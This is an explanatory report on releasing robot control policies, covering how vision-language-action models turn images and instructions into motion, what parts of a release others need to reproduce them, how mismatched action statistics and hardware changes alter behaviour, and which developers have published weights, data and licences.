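# Releasing robot control models: open weights, reproducibility and risk

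## What a robot policy is and what can be released

A robot policy is a learned function that turns camera images, joint readings and an instruction into robot movements. It replaces much of the motion code that engineers used to write by hand for each task. Developers train a policy mostly on recordings of people doing tasks, then save the trained weights in a file called a checkpoint. Anyone with that file, the software to run it and a suitable robot can use the policy. So after training, a developer has to decide whether to publish the weights, the training data, the code, all of these or nothing.

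*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) begins the field's history with Google's RT-2 of July 2023, the first model combining vision, language and robot action to be called a vision-language-action model. Three years later, developers can adapt some open models on a single consumer graphics card.

### From an instruction to a movement

*MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a robot policy was given the instruction "put the apple on the plate". The policy, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, controlled a Franka, a research arm with seven joints. The arm succeeded in all 15 attempts.

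The policy takes in images from two cameras (one on the wrist and one beside the workspace), a text instruction, and the current position of the joints and gripper. Two short labels identify the robot and the kind of command it accepts. Software converts all of this into tokens, the units that language models process, and each joint reading becomes one of 256 possible tokens. A vision-language model, which has already learned from web images and text what apples and plates look like, then processes the sequence.

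A second network, the action expert, produces the movement using a method called flow matching. During training, the developers blend a recorded movement *a* with random noise *ε* to get *x* = (1 − *t*)*ε* + *ta*, where *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from noise to movement. On the robot, it starts with random numbers and follows the predicted direction over several steps to produce 15 sets of joint positions, enough for one second of motion.

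Roboticists call the resulting batch of actions an action chunk. Kadam and Parsa write the whole policy as π(*A* | *o*), the probability of an action chunk *A* given an observation *o*, which consists of images, an instruction and the joint state.

The network outputs values on a normalised scale, and software uses stored statistics about the training data to convert them into joint positions. These go to the controller, which drives the robot's motors and runs much faster than the model. Jayaraj (2026), who heads hardware engineering at an agricultural robotics company, writes in *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* that a common industrial servo loop runs at about 1,000 cycles a second. At that rate, the controller would make about 67 corrections for each position the model supplies.

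The model receives no new input until the chunk ends, when the cameras supply new images and the cycle repeats. *MolmoAct 2* (2026), Ai2's announcement of the model, lists this as one of the model's two main weaknesses, because the robot carries out 10 to 30 moves in a row and cannot adjust if it bumps into something halfway.

### Where the behaviour comes from

Training usually has at least two stages. Pretraining gives the model broad abilities from a large, mixed dataset. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller dataset, usually for a new robot or task. Several of the models that Kadam and Parsa review needed only about 50 demonstrations for fine-tuning.

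The demonstrations come mainly from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while software records images, joint readings and commands. *缺口超过99％，全国都在“火爆”上马* (2026), a report on such sites in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, describes an operator who has a robot arm lift a plate onto a tray more than a hundred times a day. Her site had collected thirty to forty thousand recordings of that task. At a larger centre in Beijing, staff used to accept recordings in which the gripper missed once or twice before succeeding, but this year they discard any with a visible hesitation or tremor.

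Every recording comes from an embodiment, a particular robot body with its joints, gripper, cameras and controller. Developers often pretrain on data pooled from many embodiments. The best-known pool, Open X-Embodiment, holds more than a million recordings from 22 embodiments. Pooling helps a model adapt, but it does not make one checkpoint work on every robot. Ai2's model, for example, works without further training only on the three robot set-ups that dominated its data.

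The policy in the apple example is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and a language instruction and outputs robot actions. Its developers started from a model that could already interpret pictures and text. World action models usually start from a video generator, and predict future video and robot actions together. Kadam and Parsa judge VLAs better at following language and world action models better at anticipating how objects will move. World action models also tend to need more computation to run. The two families are converging, since some VLAs now predict future images too. A world action model can learn from video that contains no robot commands, so video is a larger part of what its developer could publish or keep private.

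Some robots run on neither. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from October and November 2026, are general-purpose models that control robot arms by writing and running code.

### The parts of a release

A checkpoint is one item among several, and a developer can make a separate decision about each.

| Part | What it contains | What another team can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The checkpoint | Run the policy or adapt it |
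| Inference code | Software that prepares the inputs and returns actions | Run the weights as the developer ran them |
| Fine-tuning code | Scripts and settings for further training | Adapt the policy to a new robot or task |
| Pretraining code | Scripts, settings and data proportions for the original training | Repeat the training, given the data and computers |
| Robot data | Images, joint readings, commands and instructions from demonstrations | Repeat the training, inspect the data, or train a different model |
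| Human video | Footage of people doing tasks | The same, for models that learn from people |
| Action statistics | The ranges that convert model output into robot commands | Get movements of the right size |
| Evaluation records | Videos and logs of trials, including failures | Check a reported success rate |
| Hardware design | Parts list, camera positions and mounts | Build the same set-up |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and training code are public. Fang and colleagues class π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, as open-weight, and object that such releases omit the data and training procedures others would need to reproduce or extend the work. A fully open model comes with weights, training data, training code and evaluation records, under licences that allow reuse.

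A release's label should be dated because developers can add components later, as Ai2 did with MolmoAct2. On 5 May 2026 Ai2 published the weights and a new 720-hour robot dataset. It released the fine-tuning scripts, the rest of the training data and the recordings of evaluation trials on 28 May. For those three weeks the model was open-weight with a large dataset, although its developers were already describing it as an open foundation. Checking a release against each line of the table is more informative than relying on the word "open".

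### Re-running, retraining and rebuilding

People who say that they have reproduced a robot policy may mean any of three things, and each needs different parts.

Re-running means testing the published checkpoint again under the reported conditions, which requires the weights, the inference code and a matching robot. Fang and colleagues came close when they ran π0.5-DROID, a version of Physical Intelligence's model for the same Franka set-up, on the apple task and measured 66.7% success over 15 trials. But they placed the cameras at random and used objects absent from the training data, so their figure measures the checkpoint's performance in an unfamiliar scene and neither confirms nor refutes the developer's own results.

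Retraining means training the model again from the original data and code and comparing the outcome. For Ai2's Franka policy, this would take about 9,200 processor-hours on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors: 5,760 for pretraining, 2,304 to add the action expert and 1,152 for fine-tuning. With as many processors as Ai2 used, that is a little under a week of continuous computing, not counting the training of the underlying vision-language model. A team that succeeded would have evidence that the published recipe produces the published behaviour, which re-running cannot provide.

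Rebuilding means making a comparable model from other data when the original data is not available. Fang and colleagues at Ai2 did this for one component, FAST, a tool that compresses robot movements into tokens, which Physical Intelligence had published without the data behind it. They followed the same method with a million movement sequences from five embodiments, then released both their tool and its data. Others can now inspect and modify a working equivalent, though the data behind the original remains unknown.

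### Why robot data is scarce

Withheld data matters more in robotics than in language modelling, because outsiders have less to replace it with. The largest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*), and much of that text was already on the internet, but almost nobody was recording the joint angles of a robot arm clearing a table. Somebody has to record that kind of data on a robot, or equip people with cameras, gloves or hand-held grippers and record them at work in real places.

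Collecting training data can be slow. Ai2 spent three months producing 22 hours of data for its first model of this kind. For the second, it brought in a data company and gathered 720 hours in two months, on rigs that cost under $6,000 each. Recording the data is often cheaper than preparing it for training. An unnamed industry expert put recording at about 100 yuan an hour and preparation at 500 to 700, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits*, an October 2026 article that draws on the newsletter ChinaTalk. One anonymous source is weak evidence for a price, but the ratio is useful to anyone planning to collect their own data.

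The most useful recordings may come from robots doing paid work, where failures happen in realistic conditions. Jayaraj points out that a fault on one production line often has little relevance to the next, and that customer contracts restrict access to this data. A developer may therefore have no right to publish the data that made its policy good.

The total amount of robot manipulation data is uncertain. In *Bessemer Predicts*, Levine, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) estimate that the world had roughly 300,000 hours of it in April 2026, compared with about a billion hours of internet video. They work for Bessemer Venture Partners, which has investments in robotics, and use the figure to argue that the sector needs more capital.

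Other counts conflict with Bessemer's total for the planet. In the same month, the start-up Generalist reported half a million hours of its own real-world data, which is more than that total. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap. Generalist relied on people wearing sensor-equipped pincers while doing manual tasks, according to the news story *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, so many of its hours may involve no robot. Humanoid.guide's *RoboMIND humanoid dataset surpasses 20 million downloads* cites an industry estimate of about 500,000 hours for China alone, but warns that nobody has standardised what counts.

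Hours are a poor measure of training data. At a panel covered in August by the Chinese technology site Huxiu in *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), Peng Pai, who leads world-model work at a robotics company, argued that a model might learn almost nothing from 100 kilometres on an empty road, while one plastic bag at a market junction in the morning rush could expose a real disagreement between its sensors. In late November, Caixin's *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈 行业探索多样化采集* (2026) reported that many VLAs had been trained on too narrow a range of scenes.

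Generalist disputes that data is the bottleneck. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* has the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", based on 270,000 hours of data from homes, warehouses and workplaces. That may be true for Generalist, but the largest openly available set of robot demonstrations held 3,500 hours in September 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, or just over 1% of Bessemer's estimate. Simulation fills part of the gap. The newsletter also describes an Ai2 project that generated 5,704 hours of simulated robot data and produced a policy that could put a real apple on a real plate. The researchers did not attempt cloth, rope or food, which simulators still model badly.

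### Two questions for any release

Whether others can confirm what the policy does depends on which parts are public and what outsiders can afford. A laboratory with the weights, inference code and the right robot can re-run the apple task and count successes. It also needs the data to find out why the policy succeeds, or whether the test scenes resembled the training scenes.

Running a model from Physical Intelligence's public code takes a little over 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, by the figures Jayaraj quotes, and the lightest form of fine-tuning takes 22.5. One high-end consumer graphics card can do both. A small laboratory could find a fault that the developer missed or teach an arm to sort test tubes, but someone else could train the same arm to do damage. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) distinguish deliberate physical harm from accidents and from violations of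 privacy. A release can contribute to all three, because someone can misuse the weights, a policy can run on a robot body that its developers never tested, and a dataset can show the inside of somebody's home.

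## Specifying a policy so that it moves another robot the same way

Two laboratories can download the same checkpoint, confirm that the files match, give the same instruction and still see their robots move differently. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (Tai, 2026) therefore treats the software that converts the model's output into motor commands, along with its settings, as part of the policy. If a safety review covers only the weights, the policy it approves may differ from the one the robot runs.

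### The executable policy

Tai uses "executable policy" to mean the checkpoint and everything else that determines the physical command the robot receives. It has five parts, written Π = (*f*, *I*, *Z*, *U*ₖ, *C*).

- *f* is the trained model.
- *I* is the input processing that prepares the images and the instruction.
- *Z* is the action representation, the form in which the model expresses a movement.
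- *U*ₖ is the unnormalizer, which converts the model's numbers into physical units. The label *k* selects the set of statistics it uses.
- *C* stands for the controller conventions, such as which gripper value means "closed", how often commands go out and how many actions of a chunk the robot carries out.

If the model outputs *z*, the robot receives the command *a* = *C*(*U*ₖ(*z*)). Two deployments are equivalent if they give each physical command the same probability after every history of images, instructions and joint readings. Neither matching weights nor matching values of *z* guarantees this.

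### One command worked by hand

Many policies normalise each dimension of an action with two statistics from the training data: the value that 1% of the recorded actions fall below, and the value that 99% fall below. Call the lower value *L* and the distance between the two *R*. In Tai's convention, the command is

*a* = *L* + *zR*.

If someone loads a different set of statistics, *L*′ and *R*′, the command shifts by

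Δ = (*L*′ − *L*) + *z*(*R*′ − *R*).

Suppose the correct range runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so that *L* = −0.5 and *R* = 1.0, and the model outputs *z* = 0.8. The command should be −0.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.30. With statistics from a dataset whose range runs from −0.7 to 0.7, the same output becomes −0.7 + 0.8 × 1.4 = 0.42. The difference is the change in *L* plus *z* times the change in *R*, or −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.12.

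Both of these ranges centre on zero, so the error makes every movement 40% larger but doesn't change its direction. If the ranges have different centres, the error can reverse a movement, a problem that *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (2026) illustrates with statistics from real robot datasets. If the correct range were −0.1 to 0.5 and the wrong one −0.5 to 0.5, an output of 0.4 would mean +0.14 with the correct range and −0.10 with the wrong one.

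The decoding formula also varies. Tai's version takes outputs between 0 and 1, but some codebases normalise to between −1 and 1. A decoder built for the second range would turn the 0.8 above into 0.40, even with the correct statistics. The training framework in *VLA Foundry* (2026) offers four normalisation methods and can keep separate statistics for each step of a chunk. If a developer publishes two numbers per dimension without naming the method, users can't tell from them how to decode the outputs.

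### Replaying demonstrations with the wrong statistics

Tai measured the effect on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks with recorded human demonstrations. Tai normalised the recorded actions with the correct statistics, decoded them with statistics from a related dataset, and replayed the result from the same starting state. The replacement statistics came from files that an engineer could plausibly copy by mistake from a neighbouring experiment. Tai started with 30 demonstrations from each of the benchmark's four task groups and kept only those that succeeded when decoded with the correct statistics.

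In one series, Tai blended the correct statistics with those of the LIBERO-Long group in five steps. The table gives the number of successful replays.

| Share of wrong statistics | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal, 28 demonstrations | 28 | 17 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, 26 demonstrations | 26 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The mildest full replacement on LIBERO-Goal left only 8 successes out of 28. On LIBERO-Object, each of four replacements reduced successes from 28 to 0.

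Several controls rule out simpler explanations. Replacing the statistics with an identical copy preserved all 28 successes on LIBERO-Goal. Keeping the idle frames that Tai normally filtered out changed nothing. The gripper commands were the same under every plausible replacement, so the failures came from the movement of the arm.

Tai also proposes a way to check for a mismatch without a model or a simulator, by decoding a sample of actions with both sets of statistics and reporting the average displacement. The check detects mismatches reliably but ranks them poorly by danger. On LIBERO-Goal, a replacement with an average displacement of 0.132 left 5 successes, while one with a larger displacement of 0.151 left 8.

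A replay is a fixed list of commands, whereas a working policy might use new images to correct an error that ruins a replay. Tai tested neither such a policy nor a physical robot. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 in simulation with new images after every five actions, and swapped in statistics from another set of demonstrations without changing the weights. On three tasks with the target object moved from its usual place, success fell by 17.3, 47.5 and 42.5 percentage points despite the new images. The swap was unusual, however, because the gripper never rotated in the other demonstrations, so the new statistics fixed its rotation at zero.

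An engineer might object that loading the wrong file is a configuration error and reveals nothing about the policy. Tai replies that a configuration error departs from a fixed policy, whereas these settings determine which policy the robot has. Tai adds that anyone can calculate the mismatch before the robot moves. The first point is mostly about terminology, since both sides would correct the same file. The second matters for a release because users can make the calculation only if the developer has published the right statistics.

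### Settings that travel with the software

Common tools already store some of this information. *Normalization statistics*, a guide to Physical Intelligence's models, explains that the statistics are stored alongside the checkpoint, and that anyone fine-tuning on new data must choose between keeping them and computing new ones. LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, stores the processing steps in separate files. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, the library stops with an error when a user loads a model in the old format, which is much safer than running the model with guessed processing steps.

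Conventions can also change after a policy is trained. LeRobot changed how it calibrates arms, and its migration guide, *backward compatibility*, gives corrections for older policies. The elbow command needs a shift of 90 degrees, and the shoulder command needs a shift and a change of sign, so an old policy's command of 30 degrees at the shoulder must become 60.

Even a setting stored with the weights can be the wrong one. π0.5 predicts 50 actions at a time, and the configuration in one public checkpoint has the robot carry out all 50 before it takes new images. The documented evaluation command has it carry out only 10. In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) tested both settings in simulation and counted 365 successes in 400 trials with the stored value and 391 with the documented one.

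No single number of actions between new images suits every policy. Ide and colleagues tested X-VLA, another open model, on a simulated WidowX arm. It succeeded in 94% of trials when it took new images after every 30 actions, but never when it took them after every 5.

### What a file cannot carry

Tai's definition of equivalence covers commands, but two robots can move differently when given the same command. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) showed this in *SPACE* with two Franka Research 3 arms that ran the same controller software. They recorded one movement on the first arm and replayed its commands 50 times on each arm. The average position error was 6.3 mm on the first arm and 32.6 mm on the second. They also fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of moving a box, all recorded on the first arm. The policy succeeded in 98% of trials on the first arm and 18% on the second. Lee and colleagues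 suggest wear, manufacturing differences and details such as cable tension as causes.

To fix this, they trained a policy to predict how far the gripper should move, and used a small linear model to work out the command that produces this movement on a particular arm. Fitting the linear model takes ten random motions and less than a minute. This version reached 84% on the second arm. They tested it on one task and one pair of robots. A developer has to choose this method before training the policy.

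Policies are just as sensitive to camera position. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-REPLICA*, moved a wrist camera 2 cm to the left on a low-cost test rig. π0.5's success rate at folding a towel fell from 100% over 15 trials to 40%, and its success rate at putting blocks in a box fell from 47% to zero. Switching off the rig's lighting reduced the towel-folding rate less, to 73%.

Changing the gripper can reduce a policy's success rate more than changing the whole arm. Hwang and colleagues fitted three industrial grippers to the simulated robot in turn and tested five public policies. The policies succeeded in 96 to 116 of 120 trials with the original gripper, but none succeeded in more than 30 with any of the new ones. When they kept the original gripper and swapped the arm for a UR5e, four of the five policies still succeeded in 88 to 106 trials.

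The gripper failures had different causes in different policies. When Hwang and colleagues made the original gripper look like a new one without changing its mechanics, π0.5 succeeded in 2 of 100 trials and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 in 72. With the new mechanics and the original appearance, π0.5 succeeded in 35 and GR00T in 29. Repainting the camera image to show the original gripper may therefore help one policy but do little for another.

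A rotated base is easier to correct for. Turning the robot's base by 15 degrees cut π0.5's successes from 108 to 25. Hwang and colleagues then sent the robot six small test motions, back and forth along each axis, and compared its response with that of the original set-up. If *M*₀ describes how the original set-up turns commands into movement and *M* describes how the rotated one does, multiplying each command by *M*⁻¹*M*₀ cancels the difference. With this correction, π0.5 succeeded 110 times without retraining. The method requires *M*₀, which a developer can measure on the original robot and publish in a few lines.

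Controller gains, the settings that determine how hard the motors push to correct an error, also shape what the policy learns. In *Tune to Learn* (2026), one policy ran on motors set 32 times softer than another's, yet learned to behave about five times more stiffly than the other policy. Predicting how the robot would respond to a collision requires both the gains and the weights.

The evidence on delay is mixed. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a physical robot that moved smoothly with about 40 milliseconds between sensing and action. When the researchers raised the model's computing time from 5 to 60 milliseconds, the robot jittered and performed much worse. In *vla.cpp* (2026), GR00T succeeded in at least 9 of 10 trials on one task with added delays of up to two seconds. In another test in the same paper, 49 of 50 trials succeeded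 with 16 actions per chunk, but only 19 of 50 succeeded with 50 actions per chunk, so the time without new images mattered more than the computing time in that test.

*VLALagBench* (2026) concludes that sensitivity to delay depends on the task, its speed, the policy and the way the robot executes chunks. A robot that stands still while it waits loses only time if nothing around it moves, but a robot that keeps moving while it waits acts on an old image.

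Finally, the hardware changes with use. *Physical AI* (2026) lists worn gripper pads, a shifted camera mount and warm motors as reasons why the same command can have different effects. In *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026), a humanoid danced for 9.7 minutes and finished about 1.5 metres behind its starting point, further than in trials with the same policy three months earlier. The researchers suspect that the calibration of its joints and motion sensor changed, but they have not isolated the cause. For similar reasons, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tests policies on two robots that are the same model as the training robots but contributed no training data.

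### Do robot policies travel like language models?

Jayaraj argued in June 2026 that robotics will not have a clean equivalent of Llama, the language model whose weights Meta released in 2023. Llama spread because software teams already had the tools to adapt, shrink and run it. A robot policy depends on a local control system and on a workplace that keeps changing after engineers have approved the installation. Cameras and fixtures shift, grippers lose stiffness and dirt builds up over weeks. The model may still output exactly what it did in the acceptance test, while the task has moved away from its training data. Jayaraj calls this mismatch site drift.

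This argument rests on engineering experience, not measurements, but it sets a standard that others can apply. Another team should be able to adapt the policy to its own robot, validate it and put it to useful work without help from the original developers. The team should still be able to find out what failed weeks later.

The best counterexample is *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026). One checkpoint ran on three makes of arm without retraining, because it outputs gripper movements, which local software converts into joint positions. The researchers sent the checkpoint, set-up instructions and test procedure to Hello Robot, UCLA and Ai2, whose results broadly matched their own. They say such trials test "system integration" as much as the policy. Huang and colleagues had a similar result when a newcomer built a copy of their rig at another site. π0.5 averaged 54% on the copy and 53% on the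 original, although the second site ran only one round of trials.

Fine-tuning can adapt a policy to more robots. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (11 November 2026) reports that partners adapted one checkpoint of the company's world action model to a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot. The announcement gives no success rates for those three, but it reports 80.0% for a simulated robot that was absent from the training data, compared with 52.4% for that robot's original policy. The three companies were launch partners, so their work is weak evidence of what a team could do alone.

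Jayaraj is therefore right that weights need a local control system, but results from other sites show that a well-described policy can move between laboratories. None of these cases involved months of a robot working in production, so they don't test the claim about site drift.

### A manifest for a release

A manifest is a file that records everything a user needs to reconstruct the executable policy. Tai's minimum manifest includes the checkpoint, the action statistics and the conventions for decoding and timing. The experiments above justify adding the physical set-up. Some developers would also publish the hardware design, as a contributor to the forum thread *Open Robotics in the Age of Embodied AI* recommends.

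| Field | What to record | What happens on the robot without it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Version and file hash | Behaviour changes after an unnoticed update |
| Action statistics | The file, its hash and the label that selects it | Movements are too large, too small or reversed |
| Normalisation method | Formula, output range, dimensions left unscaled, any per-step statistics | The arm drifts to one side or exceeds its normal range |
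| Action type | Joint or gripper motion, absolute or relative, units, order and reference frame | The arm lunges at the first command or moves along the wrong axis |
| Joint conventions | Zero position and positive direction of each joint | One joint bends the wrong way or sits at a constant offset |
| Gripper | Model, fingertips, force, and the values for open and closed | It opens when it should close, drops objects or crushes them |
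| Image processing | Camera order, resolution, cropping, rotation and colour format | The arm reaches smoothly to the wrong place |
| Instruction format | Exact template, including punctuation and any added text | Success falls when the wording changes slightly |
| Joint readings | Which readings the model receives, their order, units and scaling | The first movement is wrong, or errors grow near certain poses |
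| Chunk execution | Actions predicted, and actions carried out before new images | The robot continues after a bump, or hesitates between movements |
| Timing | Command rate, duration of each action, tested delay, and whether the robot waits | Motion is too fast or slow, or the arm jitters |
| Controller | Type, software version, gains and limits | The arm stops short, overshoots or presses too hard |
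| Cameras and scene | Camera models and mounts, measured positions, a reference image, lighting | The gripper misses by a similar distance each time |
| Calibration | Procedure, base orientation, and the original robot's response to test motions | A policy that works on one arm fails on another of the same model |
| Operating record | Images, commands, measured motion, interventions and repairs, starting with a good run | Technicians cannot tell a loose mount from a fault in the policy |

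The instruction row matters because small changes in wording can affect results. When Ide and colleagues added two irrelevant words to each instruction, one small model's score fell from 87.4% to 11.4%. Wrapper code, which connects a policy to a robot or simulator, deserves the same care. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) warns that a minor change to this code can alter camera images, timing or the control interface, and the benchmark's harness uses the developer's own code wherever possible.

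A developer can make the manifest testable by adding a few saved inputs with the normalised outputs and final commands they should produce, plus one recorded movement with the positions the original arm reached. The user first runs the saved inputs with the motors off. If the normalised outputs differ, the fault is in the weights, the input processing or the model software. If only the commands differ, the fault is in the decoding. The user then replays the recorded movement at low speed, without the model, and measures how far the arm's positions differ from the recorded ones. A large difference suggests a problem with calibration, the controller or wear, which the user can correct before the policy controls the arm.

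## Choosing which parts to publish

A manifest can only describe the parts that a developer chooses to publish. Robot developers have chosen very differently since 2023, and Physical Intelligence now makes different choices for its newest models than it did for its first ones.

### From closed models to public weights

Google announced RT-2 in July 2023. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) compares it to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could do many tasks without separate training for each. Google published a paper on RT-2 but kept the weights private, so other laboratories could not test or adapt the model.

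In October 2023, Google and its academic partners published Open X-Embodiment, which combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories. They released the weights of RT-1-X, a small policy trained on the combined data, but kept the much larger RT-2-X private.

Other teams then trained their own policies on the pool. Octo, whose first version appeared in December 2023, learned from about 800,000 recordings and came with weights and pretraining code. OpenVLA followed in June 2024. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues reported in *OpenVLA* (2024) that it succeeded 16.5 percentage points more often than RT-2-X across 29 tasks, although it had 7 billion parameters and RT-2-X had 55 billion. By that measure, public data had let outsiders overtake Google's closed model within a year of RT-2.

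Companies later began to publish weights that they had trained partly on private data. Physical Intelligence announced π0 in October 2024 and released it in February 2025. The company had trained the base model on Open X-Embodiment and on data from seven of its own robot platforms (Physical Intelligence, 2025). Users got the weights and the code to run and fine-tune them, but not the company's own recordings.

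### What each release contains

The table covers announcements up to 1 December 2026. "Unconfirmed" means that the announcements and reports discussed below do not make clear whether a part was released, so anyone who needs it should check the repository first.

| Release | Weights | Inference code | Fine-tuning code | Pretraining code | Training data | Evaluation records | Licence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
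| MolmoAct 2 (Ai2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | All | Yes | Unconfirmed | Weights 5 May 2026, the rest by 28 May |
| Praxis-1 (Runway) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not included | Not included | Scores only | Apache 2.0 | 11 November 2026 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Benchmark code | Unconfirmed | 5 August 2026 |
| π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 (Physical Intelligence's openpi) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not included | Company recordings not included | Unconfirmed | Apache 2.0 for the repository | February and September 2025 |
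| GR00T N1.7 (Nvidia) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Allows commercial use | 17 April 2026 |
| GR00T 2 (Nvidia) | Promised for December | Promised | Promised | Unconfirmed | 100,000 hours of human video | Unconfirmed | None announced by 18 November | Announced 9 November 2026 |
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA (Tencent) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | 2,163 of about 10,000 hours | Unconfirmed | Apache 2.0 | Mid-2026 |
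| SPEAR-1 (INSAIT) | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 22 October 2025 |
| Physical Intelligence's newest models | Hosted only | Hosted | Hosted | No | No | No | Service terms | 13 October 2026 |
| Gemini Robotics (Google) | No | No | No | No | No | No | None | Announced March 2025 |
| Helix (Figure) | No | No | No | No | No | No | None | Announced February 2025 |

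The last two rows describe the systems as their developers announced them. Google gave Gemini Robotics to selected testers, and Figure built Helix for its own humanoid robots.

MolmoAct 2 is the most complete release in the table, but two cells still need checking. Ai2 said its 28 May update opened "the full code and training data", but its list of additions doesn't include pretraining scripts. A team planning to repeat the pretraining should look for them before reserving several thousand processor-hours. Ai2 didn't name a licence in the announcement either, so anyone planning a product should check the terms first. Ai2 also published a reference hardware set-up with two arms, three cameras, a mount and a simple table.

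Xiaomi's release starts with post-training on real robots and covers everything from there to deployment, plus code for running benchmarks, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). Before post-training, the model learned from more than 100,000 hours of movements that people recorded with hand-held grippers. Xiaomi (2026) found that success on real robots kept rising with the amount of this pretraining data and showed no sign of levelling off.

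The weights give other people much of the benefit of those 100,000 hours without the recordings. With an average of under 10 hours of demonstrations for each new task, Xiaomi's model reached 75% success over four tasks, compared with 40% for π0.5. A laboratory that downloads the weights can adapt the model with little new data, but it can't inspect the original training data.

Some developers publish part of their data. Tencent has published about 22% of its data, according to figures in *Tencent and Qwen Trained Robot Policies Without Teleoperation*, a 2026 newsletter article. Huxiu reported that Nvidia's GR00T 2 learned from about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of hand-held gripper recordings and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. Nvidia has published 100,000 hours of the human video, about a quarter of it. A sample of this size lets others judge the quality of the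 recordings and train smaller models, but not repeat the original training or check whether a test scene appears in the unpublished part.

Alibaba's Qwen team did the reverse with its manipulation model, drawing much of the training data from public sources without making the finished policy public. It assembled about 38,100 hours of data from open robot datasets, human video and robot demonstrations synthesised from human ones. The newsletter reports that downloadable weights were still restricted to an enterprise pilot. Two of the suite's three models reportedly had public repositories, but a public repository doesn't necessarily contain the weights.

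Nvidia has also called a model open before publishing its weights. In April, it had already put an early-access version of an earlier model, GR00T N1.7, on Hugging Face and GitHub under a licence that allows commercial use (Nvidia, 2026). In November, *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) introduced GR00T 2 on Nvidia's blog as an open model, but Huxiu wrote that the weights, code and adaptation methods would follow in December. *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* (Maldonado, 2026) noted that these did not yet have a licence. Companies such as Foxconn and Siemens were already working with the model. Nvidia again listed GR00T 2 among its open models on 1 December.

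### Physical Intelligence's newest models

Physical Intelligence released π0 about three months after announcing it, and π0.5 about five months after its announcement. The company's list of its work includes two later generations, π\*0.6 from November 2025 and π0.7 from April 2026, but the documentation for its public repository, *openpi*, covers only π0, π0-FAST and π0.5.

Physical Intelligence now offers its latest models through a hosted service, which it announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (13 October 2026). A customer uploads demonstrations and starts the fine-tuning, which runs on computers the company manages. The customer's robot then gets its actions from the hosted model over a network. The announcement links to public code for π0 and π0.5 but doesn't mention a download for any newer model.

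Hosting saves customers from running their own training hardware, but some early users had trouble with network connections. The company also says it can update the hosted models rapidly, which makes improvements easy to deliver. But customers have no checkpoint file to hash, so they depend on the company to tell them when the policy has changed. Anyone who has approved a robot for use near people would want the contract to require that notice.

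Even the older, downloadable models differ in how much of their training data a user can trace. One openpi checkpoint learned to uncap pens from public recordings, while another learned to fold towels from the company's internal recordings. The repository also includes instructions for training on DROID, a public dataset of Franka robot recordings. The company calls this process an approximate version of the pipeline behind one of its checkpoints. A table with one row per company hides these differences, so a careful developer would list each checkpoint separately.

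### Licences for code and weights

Apache 2.0, the most common licence in the table, lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material, including in commercial products. But a repository's licence may not determine the terms for the weights, because many robot policies start from somebody else's vision-language model.

π0.5 is an example. ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded an Apache 2.0 licence for openpi in February 2025. A copy of the model card Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, which describes a converted version of the same weights, instead lists the licence for Gemma, Google's family of language models. Physical Intelligence built π0.5 on PaliGemma, which belongs to that family, and Google's terms forbid certain uses. OpenVLA has the same complication, since its developers released their code under the permissive MIT licence but built the model on Meta's Llama 2,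 which has its own terms.

A release should state the licence for the code, the weights and each dataset separately, and name the model it started from. Otherwise, a company that reads only the repository's front page could build a product under terms that don't apply to the part it uses.

### Three ways to define openness

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. As access increases, outsiders can study and audit more, but the developer has less control over how people use the model.

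*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) grades model releases by which parts they include. Class III, the lowest, requires the model's architecture, final weights and basic documentation. Class II adds the code for training, evaluating and running the model, along with key datasets. Class I adds the full training data, a detailed research paper and intermediate checkpoints. Every part needs a suitable open licence.

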